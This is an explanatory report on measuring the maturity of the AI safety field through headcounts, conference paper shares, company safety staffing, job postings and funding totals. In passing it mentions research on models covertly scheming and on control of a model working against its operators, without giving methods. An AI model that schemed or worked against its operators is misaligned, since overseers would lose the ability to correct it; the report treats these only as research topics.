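# Measuring the maturity of AI safety as a field without academic milestones

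## What makes a research field mature, and why look beyond academic signs?

AI safety is work to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm through misuse, failure or the pursuit of unintended goals. Technical work includes alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), interpretability (studying a model's internals to learn how it produces its outputs), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Non-technical work consists of policy, governance and advocacy.

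Companies, nonprofits, universities and governments all do AI safety work. Frontier companies (those that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) have their own safety researchers, who publish mainly on alignment and testing. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which compared company and university research, found that companies consistently gave low priority to policy and to risks that appear after a model's release. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research do technical work, and another, METR, evaluates the companies' models. UC Berkeley has had an AI safety research centre since 2016, and the British government runs an AI Security Institute.

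AI safety began mostly outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, modern alignment research grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about 25 years ago, and until recently most academics dismissed the subject as fringe. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a lot of AI safety work.) Academic interest is now strong, but training a frontier model in 2025 took over 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and computer science departments are not set up to spend on that scale. Judging the field in the usual way, by its journals and professorships, may therefore be misleading.

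### Four things "mature" can mean

A research field is mature to the extent that it has stable institutions, trained people, shared methods, reliable knowledge and influence on practice. People who disagree about whether AI safety is mature often have different parts of this definition in mind, so it helps to consider each part separately.

In the simplest sense, a mature research field is a large one, measured in people and money. A field can also be mature in the sense of being institutionally stable, so that its organisations, careers and funding would survive the loss of a founder, a big donor or a friendly government. It can have reliable knowledge, meaning results that a rival group could reproduce and build on. And it can influence practice, through engineers who use its methods or legislators who write its findings into rules.

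A field can have one of these without the others. Hammarfelt, in an encyclopedia article on academic disciplines, retells Kurt Danziger's account of how psychology took over areas such as personality and motivation, to which it had contributed little of importance. This helped psychologists as a profession, but absorbing the subjects intellectually was much harder than taking them over institutionally, and the discipline became fragmented. Anyone judging psychology by its departments would have thought it was thriving.

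### What a field needs, according to Bridgespan

The Bridgespan Group, which advises foundations and nonprofits, has an account of fields that does not depend on universities. Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues (2020), in *Field Building for Population-Level Change*, studied more than 35 fields, among them malaria eradication, bail reform and hospice care, and interviewed over 30 of their leaders. They define a field as a set of people and organisations working on a common social problem, often with a common knowledge base. They then name five characteristics that an observer can look for, each with a point at which it counts as mature:

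- a knowledge base of academic and practical research, mature when it is robust and still evolving;
- actors, mature when they are varied, complement one another and share an identity;
- a field-level agenda, the main approaches that the actors pursue, mature when it is clear but can still change;
- infrastructure, the meetings, intermediaries and shared services that connect everyone, mature when it adapts to new conditions;
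- resources, in money and other support, mature when they are sufficient and likely to last.

In the fields studied, the five advanced at roughly the same rate. Several fields had been at the earliest stage for decades, so time alone did not bring progress.

This checklist is useful, but it is a weak measure of maturity. Farnham and colleagues set no threshold for "sufficient" or "robust", so two assessors could easily disagree. They also restrict the scheme to social change and exclude academic subjects, whereas AI safety is partly both. The list itself has changed over time. An earlier Bridgespan framework, from 2009, also had five components, but Bridgespan's *How Field Catalysts Galvanize Social Change* lists them as shared identity, codified standards of practice, a knowledge base, leadership with grassroots support, and funding with supportive policies. *Field Building on Multiple Timescales*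 (Nothmann, Farnham and Slobig, 2026) includes a sixth characteristic, public-sector systems, which suits AI safety rather well because much of the field's effort is directed at governments.

### The academic milestones, and the case for them

Krishnan's *What Are Academic Disciplines?* (2009) lists six marks of a discipline: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge, theories that organise it, a technical language, its own research methods, and an institutional form (taught subjects, departments and professional associations). Krishnan considers institutional form perhaps the most crucial because it lets a discipline reproduce itself from one generation to the next. Founders of a new discipline therefore usually start by creating a professorial chair. Hammarfelt's article adds textbooks, journals, conferences and control over a labour market. An academic milestone is any university-based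 sign of this kind, including citation counts.

These academic signs have practical value beyond prestige. In peer review, experts who did not write a paper, and may not like it, look for its faults. In *An Alignment Journal*, which announces a new peer-reviewed venue, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) call this a public good that the field undersupplies because individual reviewers get so little for doing it. Transformer describes a critique of research on scheming, the covert pursuit by a model of its own goals. The critics compare this work with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, on the grounds that a small, tight-knit group of authors who already expect to find the behaviour may read too much into what they see. Other academics complain that newcomers to interpretability "rediscover" methods that already exist. Outside reviewers are well placed to catch both problems.

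University researchers also do not work for the companies whose products they study. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how things would look. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous recollections about a single company, but other companies also have an incentive to protect their image. People also avoid starting projects that they don't expect to get cleared.

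Finally, journals leave a record that outsiders can check. A minister or a judge cannot assess an interpretability result, so they need some sign that competent strangers have. A second post about the new venue, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, makes this point about workshop papers, which carry little weight in public discussion of AI risk because peer-reviewed work counts for more there.

### What the milestones miss

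But people who do AI safety work often have good reasons to skip the venues that would make it visible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in frontier AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape. Enough overworked reviewers hand the job to a chatbot that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, publicly condemned the practice. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the standard venues, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Only the first two reasons raise concerns about the quality of the work, and neither shows that it is bad.

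The journal's timetable shows that an academic milestone can lag behind a field's other institutions. *The Alignment Journal*, a post of September 2026, announced that the editors were starting to invite papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. An early adviser to the project was at the time chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, so a government had set up an institute for the subject before this journal existed. The journal also won't cover the whole field. Its editors intend to turn away benchmark papers and evaluations of models' capabilities without a theoretical advance, and for now they are unlikely to review work on governance or security engineering. That excludes much of what METR and the government institutes do.

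Conference papers give a fuller but lopsided picture. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 concerned interpretability and only nine concerned control, the study of how to keep a model from doing damage even if it is working against its operators. The count excludes preprints, reports and blog posts, which the compilers warn make up a large part of safety work. Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also point out that companies publish little of their work on frontier models.

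The same data also give a reason to keep academic signs. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the compilers could retrieve had one. Even allowing for the links the compilers missed, which they put at about 10%, most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. A census of those organisations would miss nearly all of these researchers.

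Academic milestones also depend on funding. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on Early Field Growth*, which drew on case studies from bioethics to cryonics, concluded that funding conferences, courses, professorships and research centres often helps a young academic field grow. A new chair in AI safety may therefore reflect a donor's priorities rather than the field's maturity.

### From money to reduced risk

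The alternatives to academic signs measure different stages of a single process. Research takes inputs of people and money and produces outputs such as papers, software tools and tests. Some outputs lead to uptake, such as a company changing how it trains a model or a legislature changing a law. If the research was sound and the uptake genuine, the risk of harm falls.

| Measure | Place in the process | Sense of maturity it bears on |
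|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Input | Size |
| Budgets | Input | Size; stability, if the money has several sources |
| Training fellowships | Input (they turn money into trained people) | Size; stability |
| Techniques used in deployed AI systems | Uptake | Influence on practice |
| Uptake in policy documents | Uptake | Influence on practice |
| Government safety institutes | Uptake, and input as well, since they hire and spend | Stability; influence on practice |

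No row is mainly about reliable knowledge. This gap comes from leaving out academic signs such as peer review, which exists to check knowledge. If a technique stays in a product used by millions, that is some evidence that the knowledge behind it is reliable, but a company may also keep it because it is cheap or because customers like the result.

No row covers reduced risk either, and the history of tobacco control shows why that matters. Nothmann and colleagues describe how the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health charity, began paying for policy analysis and state coalitions in the early 1990s. The funding produced work, but five years later teenage smoking had gone up. The foundation then brought in a much wider set of allies and helped launch the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and youth smoking has since fallen by 94% from its 1996 level. The foundation could correct its approach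 because surveys counted teenage smokers. No equivalent survey exists for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the field of AI safety could keep growing for a long time without finding out that it was failing.

### Four tests for any measure

An indicator is something observable used as a proxy for something that isn't. Four questions help decide how far to trust an indicator, and the conference count is a convenient example to test them on.

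Safety's share of accepted papers measures how far the topic has entered mainstream machine learning, as the people who compiled the figure say. It does not measure the size of the field, let alone the quality of the work.

The count does less well on consistency, because two people could reasonably credit papers to organisations in different ways. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, MATS, a training fellowship, comes first with 48 papers and Google DeepMind has 42. If any author's affiliation is enough, Google DeepMind comes first with 107. The line between safety and neighbouring topics, such as fairness or the truthfulness of models, is also blurred, though the compilers published their rubric so that others can challenge it.

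The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the conferences also more than quadrupled in size, so safety papers' share of the total rose about 25-fold. The AI safety field did not cause all of that increase. The largest proportional jump in the share came between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT had made language models the centre of attention, and many researchers would presumably have studied the models' faults without encouragement from anyone in AI safety.

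Researchers could inflate a count of AI safety papers if the classifier behind it reads only titles and abstracts, because they could add a sentence about safety to a paper on something else. There is no evidence that many do this, and at present they would gain little by it, but that would change if funders began to reward the count. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, gives reputation points and badges for useful contributions. The points were meant as a sign of helpfulness, but some users came to want them for their own sake and found other ways to collect them. *An Alignment Journal* notes that the site has repeatedly adjusted its points and badge thresholds to reduce this gaming, and predicts similar trouble with the journal's own scheme for paying reviewers.

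## How many people work on AI safety, and what does the number show?

Headcount is the simplest measure of a field's size, but nobody keeps an official register of AI safety researchers, so estimates rely on websites, LinkedIn profiles and guesswork.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to count the people working on AI safety. In September 2025, McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount spread over several part-time people. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so on these figures the field nearly tripled in three years.

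Nobody seems to have published a comparable list for 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* (2026) gives a larger figure of 2,000 to 3,500 people working full-time on AI safety research in 2025. But a language model that checked the wiki's citations in April 2026 rated this figure only partly supported, because the cited source's figure of a few thousand covers people working on major AI risks in general.

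### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed organisations using Google, an AI research tool and data from Ryan Kidd of the training fellowship MATS. The technical list has 70 organisations, of which 67 were active in 2025. Most are companies or nonprofits, but a professor's research group also counts as an organisation. For each one, McAleese checked the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an "intuitive guess" at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). The guesses for the active organisations add up to 604 FTEs. The non-technical list has 49 organisations and 500 FTEs.

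Six organisations account for 210 of the 604 technical FTEs: the UK AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and Goodfire, an interpretability company (29). The other 61 average between six and seven each. A bad guess about one large employer therefore distorts the total more than overlooking several small groups.

The estimates for individual organizations are rough guesses. The post originally listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The duplicate was a mistake, not an attempt to separate the core team from hackathon volunteers, and the corrected table has a single row of 30. Some entries are also out of date. The table lists David Krueger's group of 15 at Cambridge, although he is now at the University of Montreal.

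### Why the growth rate is unreliable

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% in organisations. At 21%, the number of FTEs doubles about every three and a half years.

McAleese had no staffing history for the organisations, so this growth rate is based on a model that gives each one its present staff for every year since it was founded. The model's total for 2016 is the sum of the 2025 staff of every organisation that was open in 2016. The total can therefore rise only when an organisation opens and fall only when one closes. Hiring at an existing organisation adds nothing to growth, because it raises that organisation's figure for every year. The model gives Google DeepMind 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it was founded, and would give it 60 for that year if the company doubled its safety staff today.

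A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, while the model's estimate was roughly 50. McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high and said this assumption was the reason.

The 2022 post had used a different assumption, under which an organisation starts with one FTE and grows in a straight line to its present size. Applying both assumptions to the 2025 table produces two very different histories:

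| Year | Technical FTEs if each organisation always had its present staff | Technical FTEs if each organisation grew in a straight line from one |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 108 | 34 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |

In 2022, McAleese estimated about 300, which lies between the two columns' figures for that year. Annual growth from 2022 to 2025 is 16% using the left-hand column, 56% using the right-hand column, and 26% starting from McAleese's 300. The 26% is probably the best of these because it compares estimates made in 2022 and 2025, instead of reconstructing the 2022 number later. But McAleese included more organisations in 2025, so part of the increase may come from the longer list.

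The table also shows why McAleese's upward revisions for past years are only weak evidence that the present total is much too low. A reader had noticed these revisions: for 2016, the 2022 post gives fewer than 50 technical researchers and the 2025 post gives more than 100. The reader suggested that each edition finds people who had already been working on safety for years, so the true current figure might be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese replied that the new post included more organisations and also used a different model. For 2016, the change of model explains the whole increase, since the new list of organisations with the old model's assumption gives only 34. The technical field may still be much larger than 604.

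Another reader thought that the curves were starting to flatten in 2025, but McAleese pointed out that the year wasn't over. The last year or two on a graph like this will also tend to look slow regardless of how fast the field is growing, because new organisations are usually small and their later growth will appear only in future editions of the model. Organisations founded in 2025 contribute 24 FTEs, compared with 136 for those founded in 2023.

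The non-technical growth figures also have problems. McAleese fitted a straight line and reported growth of about 30% a year, but a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling and 30% can only be some kind of average. The fivefold rise from 100 FTEs in 2022 to 500 in 2025 is also doubtful. In the post's non-technical table, which has slightly fewer organisations than the text, 253 of 489 FTEs are at organisations founded before 2022. If the 2022 estimate was right, those organisations must have more than doubled their staff. McAleese more likely counted some of them more generously the second time, or left them out the first time.

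McAleese also cites Google Scholar profiles as evidence of growth. In 2022, 45 researchers had the "AI governance" tag on their profiles, and by 2025 more than 300 did. These counts don't depend on estimates of staff numbers, but adding a tag takes almost no effort, and people may have relabelled work they were already doing.

### Who belongs on the list?

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations, a smaller group than people who work on AI safety. Many academics do safety research, some of them full-time, without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation. The researcher also thought that the Berkeley centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the estimated 10, and that Chinese groups were missing, including some with "safety" in their names. The technical list has only one group at a Chinese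 university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University.

McAleese accepted most of this and replied that the total is a proxy that leaves out people such as a language-model researcher who splits the week between ordinary benchmarks and alignment. McAleese considered adding an "other" category for them.

The conference papers discussed in the previous section support the objection, because most of the 2026 safety papers had no known link to a safety organisation or funder. Many of their authors may have written one safety paper and spent the rest of the year on something else, so the gap in FTEs is surely smaller than the gap in papers, though it is unlikely to be small.

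The list also overcounts in places. McAleese gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 non-technical FTEs, but a member of its staff said the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics and guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work, or about six FTEs, concerned the risks of advanced AI. The same person expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese said that the estimates already included a guess at the relevant fraction, which might be too high in some cases, and offered to lower the centre's figure. The Berkeley researcher also recognised that not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but still expected the people missing from the list to outnumber those wrongly on it. That seems right for technical work, but it is harder to tell for non-technical work because the boundary between AI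 safety and general AI policy is so vague.

### How many safety staff do the companies have?

McAleese's total for the three leading frontier companies is 85 technical FTEs: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers found this surprisingly low, and one thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese explained that the figures covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. The figures came partly from the companies' published research agendas and papers, so a company that publishes less will seem to have fewer safety staff.

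This method also misses people who work on safety part of the time, even though FTEs are supposed to include them. If 200 engineers each spent a fifth of their week on safety, their work would add up to 40 FTEs, as many as Anthropic's entire entry, but the count would include none of it. McAleese acknowledged this weakness.

The figure of 40 people for Anthropic also looks low given how many safety teams the company has. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists 13, which would average about three people each. McAleese might not count some of those teams, such as Trust and Safety or Societal Impacts, but the rest would still be tiny.

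Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gave a very different number and compared the companies' investment in safety roles to a rounding error. The companies had declined to provide staff figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. They made up about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

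Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, using a broad definition of safety work. It counted security staff and people trying to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It also counted temporary safety fellows, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and even participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Many bug bounty participants are presumably not employees, in which case 3.4% is a little too high as a share of the workforce.

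OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low but declined to give better ones. Anthropic said its figure, 119, "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of all its key teams. This may well be true, but it is convenient for a company that markets itself on safety, and outsiders can't check it.

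Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 raises the technical total from 604 to 892 (604 − 85 + 373), an increase of almost half. It also raises the companies' share from 14% to 42%. On McAleese's count, AI safety consists mostly of nonprofits, university groups and a government institute, but if the companies' share is 42%, a few companies could shrink the field drastically by changing their priorities.

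But the figure of 892 combines a broad definition for the companies with a narrow one for everybody else, so it isn't a corrected total. The two counts were also six months apart, and Olson's includes xAI, which McAleese's list leaves out. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition, which could be broader still. Arb Research includes "iterative alignment" in its survey, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs until it behaves as people want. The companies' post-training teams, which refine a model after its initial training, do most of this work, and Arb Research puts them at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense".

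| Source | Who counts as safety staff | Where | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | Teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 85 |
| Mint | Anyone whose full-time work makes AI safe or trustworthy, including security staff and temporary fellows | The same three and xAI | 373 |
| Arb Research | Post-training staff who adjust models' behaviour | Most AI companies | More than 500 |

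Whether post-training staff belong in the count depends on what the count is for. Their work makes models less likely to help with a crime or ignore an instruction, but a company would need most of them even if it had no interest in safety, because customers don't want to pay for a model that ignores them. A count of everyone who works on making models behave should include them, while a count of the effort that depends on concern about AI risk should leave out most of them, along with many security staff. The same person can move in or out of the second count from one month to the next, depending on the project.

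xAI is a good example of how far judgements can differ. Olson's count covers it, and Arb Research lists two teams there, Applied Safety and Model Evaluation, with a nominal focus on misuse. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

### Why the number can rise while the share falls

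Olson's main complaint was about the share of staff working on safety, which can fall even while a company hires more safety researchers. For example, Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. Most of the new hires would work in product development, engineering, research and sales.

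Olson's column has no separate figure for OpenAI, but suppose that 3.4% of the 4,500, or 153 people, worked on safety. If OpenAI hired another 50 safety staff while the whole company grew by 78%, the safety staff would grow by a third, to 203, but their share would drop to 2.5%. Keeping the share at 3.4% would take 272 safety staff. The share falls whenever safety staff grow more slowly than the company.

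Anthropic has grown even faster, from a workforce of about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to a stock-market filing described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found there would be 13% of the earlier workforce but only 2% of the later one, so any percentage for a company growing this fast needs a date.

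For research, such as finding out how to detect deception in a model, the number of safety staff matters more than their share of the company's workforce. The research doesn't become harder when the company hires more salespeople. The share is more useful for product reviews before release, because more products mean more to review, and a safety team that grows more slowly than the rest of the company may fall behind.

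The share of staff who work on safety is also hard to compare between companies. Google's salespeople sell DeepMind's models but aren't on DeepMind's payroll, while Anthropic and OpenAI employ their own. If all three companies had equally large safety teams and equally large research departments, DeepMind would therefore have the highest percentage. Safety staff as a share of research staff would be a fairer comparison, but the companies don't publish either number.

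A reader of McAleese's post estimated that the number of people across the industry making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year, and concluded that technical safety, at 21%, was falling behind. The 21% is unreliable for the reasons above. At 26%, technical safety would still be growing more slowly, but the gap is small given how rough the 30–40% estimate is.

### What job advertisements and company surveys add

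Job advertisements are one of the few things companies have to make public to hire. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, analysed the open roles at frontier companies in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of roles in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

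These figures are consistent with the companies' commercial side growing fastest, but they show little about safety. Denain and Hutcheson report no separate figure for safety roles, which could be counted under research, engineering or policy. They also warn that an advertisement describes a job a company wants to fill, so it doesn't show how many people already work there. A team with 20 vacancies could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none. Research hiring could also have risen while its share of vacancies fell, if the total number of vacancies grew. Counting advertisements for safety roles every few months, with a fixed definition, would at least show whether demand for safety staff was rising.

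Another way to get a count is to ask the companies, as the Future of Life Institute did in a survey for the Summer 2026 edition of its index. It asked each company to list the teams that focus primarily on technical safety research and give the approximate number of technical FTEs in each, and it provided examples of the topics that count. Companies were to count each person only once, under their main team, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Full answers would settle most of the differences between McAleese's figures and Olson's.

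Five companies returned the survey, but only one gave a headcount. The Chinese company Z.ai reported "10+" technical full-time equivalents in its Safety Center, which works on product safety, such as blocking attempts to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI named the people who lead its safety work and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving their sizes. The published survey shows no answer from Google DeepMind to this question.

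The companies may have reasons for this besides embarrassment. Staff numbers can help a competitor, and people who move between projects are hard to classify. But approximate figures would have been enough for the survey, and Anthropic had recently complained that an outside estimate was far too low. Arb Research roughly estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of all staff at one large company, less than 3% at two others, less than 2% at a fourth and less than 1% at a fifth. These are upper limits based on public information, so although they are broadly in line with Olson's 3.4%, they don't add much confidence to it.

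### Teams that close or change their names

A count of people on named safety teams can change when a company reorganizes, even if nobody's work changes. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous blog post and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI moved the seven staff of its Mission Alignment team to other roles. If they continued the same work elsewhere in the company, a count of people on named safety teams would miss all seven. If they moved to product work, a count based on LinkedIn might still include them for months because their profiles were out of date.

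OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge, and promised 20% of its computing power for safety research. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Sutskever and Leike had left. Arb Research found no named successor to the team in 2025, though OpenAI still had teams for alignment, interpretability and other safety work. By then Leike was leading a team at Anthropic. A move like his doesn't change the total number of people working on AI safety. For anyone tracking OpenAI's commitment to safety, the end of the team matters more than the number of people who left.

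McAleese's tables contain similar cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed its activities, so it appears on the technical list as an organisation of 10 FTEs that closed in 2024 and on the non-technical list as an advocacy group of five founded the same year. Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University, with five FTEs, also closed in 2024, and a year later Bowman was running a team that tests alignment at Anthropic. When a university group closes and its expertise moves to a company, a record of openings and closings shows only the closure.

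A headcount also doesn't reflect differences in what people know. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, and David Robinson resigned the same week. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major model. He blamed the company's culture and thought that new rules alone would not fix it. A company can replace four people by the end of the year, but the replacements won't know as much about its systems or what went wrong before.

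A headcount also doesn't show whether a safety team can stop anything. Former employees told Olson that they had rarely seen a company hold back a model over safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, a power the leadership would still have if twice as many people advised the group.

### How many people would be enough?

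Some of McAleese's readers asked whether 1,100 people was a lot. One compared it with the 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs in the United Kingdom, but another objected that most green jobs are not research jobs. McAleese suggested large scientific projects as a better comparison, with about 3,000 researchers on the Human Genome Project and a similar number working on site at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. These two figures came from ChatGPT with web search. McAleese concluded that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader answered that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

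These comparisons can't settle the matter, because nobody knows how much work it will take to make advanced AI safe. The Human Genome Project had a clear goal and a known method, so its managers could work out roughly how many people they needed. The number of people is also a poor guide to what they achieve. According to Mint, a core team of about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of the protein-folding work that won the company's chief executive a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

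Automation makes headcounts even harder to interpret. In an amended stock-market filing, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026 and was increasingly running experiments and automating evaluations and safety audits. Rai (2026) reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the average engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. A safety team of 40 in 2026 can run far more tests than a team of 40 could in 2024, and how many more depends largely on how much computing power the company lets it use. However, more code doesn't necessarily mean more safety, and someone still has to check what the model produces.

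## What do safety budgets reveal about the field?

Safety budgets cover computing power as well as people, so they can show growth that a headcount misses. Donors give grants to nonprofits and universities, while companies pay for their own safety teams and set aside some of their computing power for safety work. Donors publish much of what they give, but companies, which may well spend more, publish almost nothing about their spending.

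### How much do the grants add up to?

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the biggest donor to AI safety by far. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes mainly from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, and it expected to pass $1 billion for the year.

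Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares 13 funders as of November 2026. Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund safety projects, warns that many of the figures are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
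| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |

The total more than triples, but the 2025 column mostly records grants, while the 2026 column partly consists of targets. Longview, for example, has taken down the page that stated its $200 million target. Some money also appears twice, because Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants.

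Even Coefficient's total for 2025 depends on what one counts. Its public database lists $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, which Manifund adds to get $409 million. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million. These totals differ by as much as $85 million, more than any other funder on the list gave that year. Past totals also change. The figure for the catastrophic-risk fund was $97 million until the autumn of 2026, when it fell by $12 million within weeks, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. For 2024, Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* lists about $50 million, less than a third of what Coefficient reports.

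The database is also slow to update. In the autumn of 2026 it showed $287 million for the year so far, less than Coefficient had committed in August alone. It omitted Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Anyone relying on the database would have thought Coefficient was giving less than in 2025.

Funders also define AI safety differently. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has an "AI resilience" programme that combines AI model safety with cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. On its website, the foundation describes biosecurity as preparing for both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks, so an "AI safety" total could include a grant for detecting ordinary flu. Coefficient reports biosecurity separately. Including it would raise Coefficient's 2025 figure from $351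 million to $416 million.

Companies give grants too. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The project has over £27 million from backers that include two of the funders on Manifund's list, so adding its total to its backers' totals would count the same money twice.

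Other companies give computing power instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service, and Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. Donors set the price of these gifts themselves, and the gifts may cost them much less to provide.

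### Does any company publish a safety budget?

No frontier AI company seems to publish its safety budget. Anthropic came closest to having to disclose one when it prepared to go public, because a prospectus details a company's finances. But according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus. In the same document, it warned investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

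The six AI companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 could honour its four voluntary commitments without revealing what they spend on safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the commitments: internal controls on models, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the results.

The best available figure is the share of Anthropic's AI research computing power that went to safety, which was about 6% in a sample week in July, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic published the figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. A measurement is better than a promise, but this one covers a single week, and Anthropic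 decided what counted.

Much of the work could count as either safety or capability research. For example, training a model to admit when it doesn't know something makes the model safer, and customers also prefer models that do this. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so it calls its 6% figure conservative. Suppose 6% of a company's research computing goes to projects that serve only safety, and another 10% goes to projects that serve safety and product quality equally. The safety share is 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if half of the shared work counts as safety, and 16% if all of it does.

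As with post-training staff, a better rule would leave out work that the company would have paid for anyway, but outsiders can rarely identify that work. Until companies agree on a rule, differences in the share of their budgets that goes to safety will partly reflect how they do their accounting.

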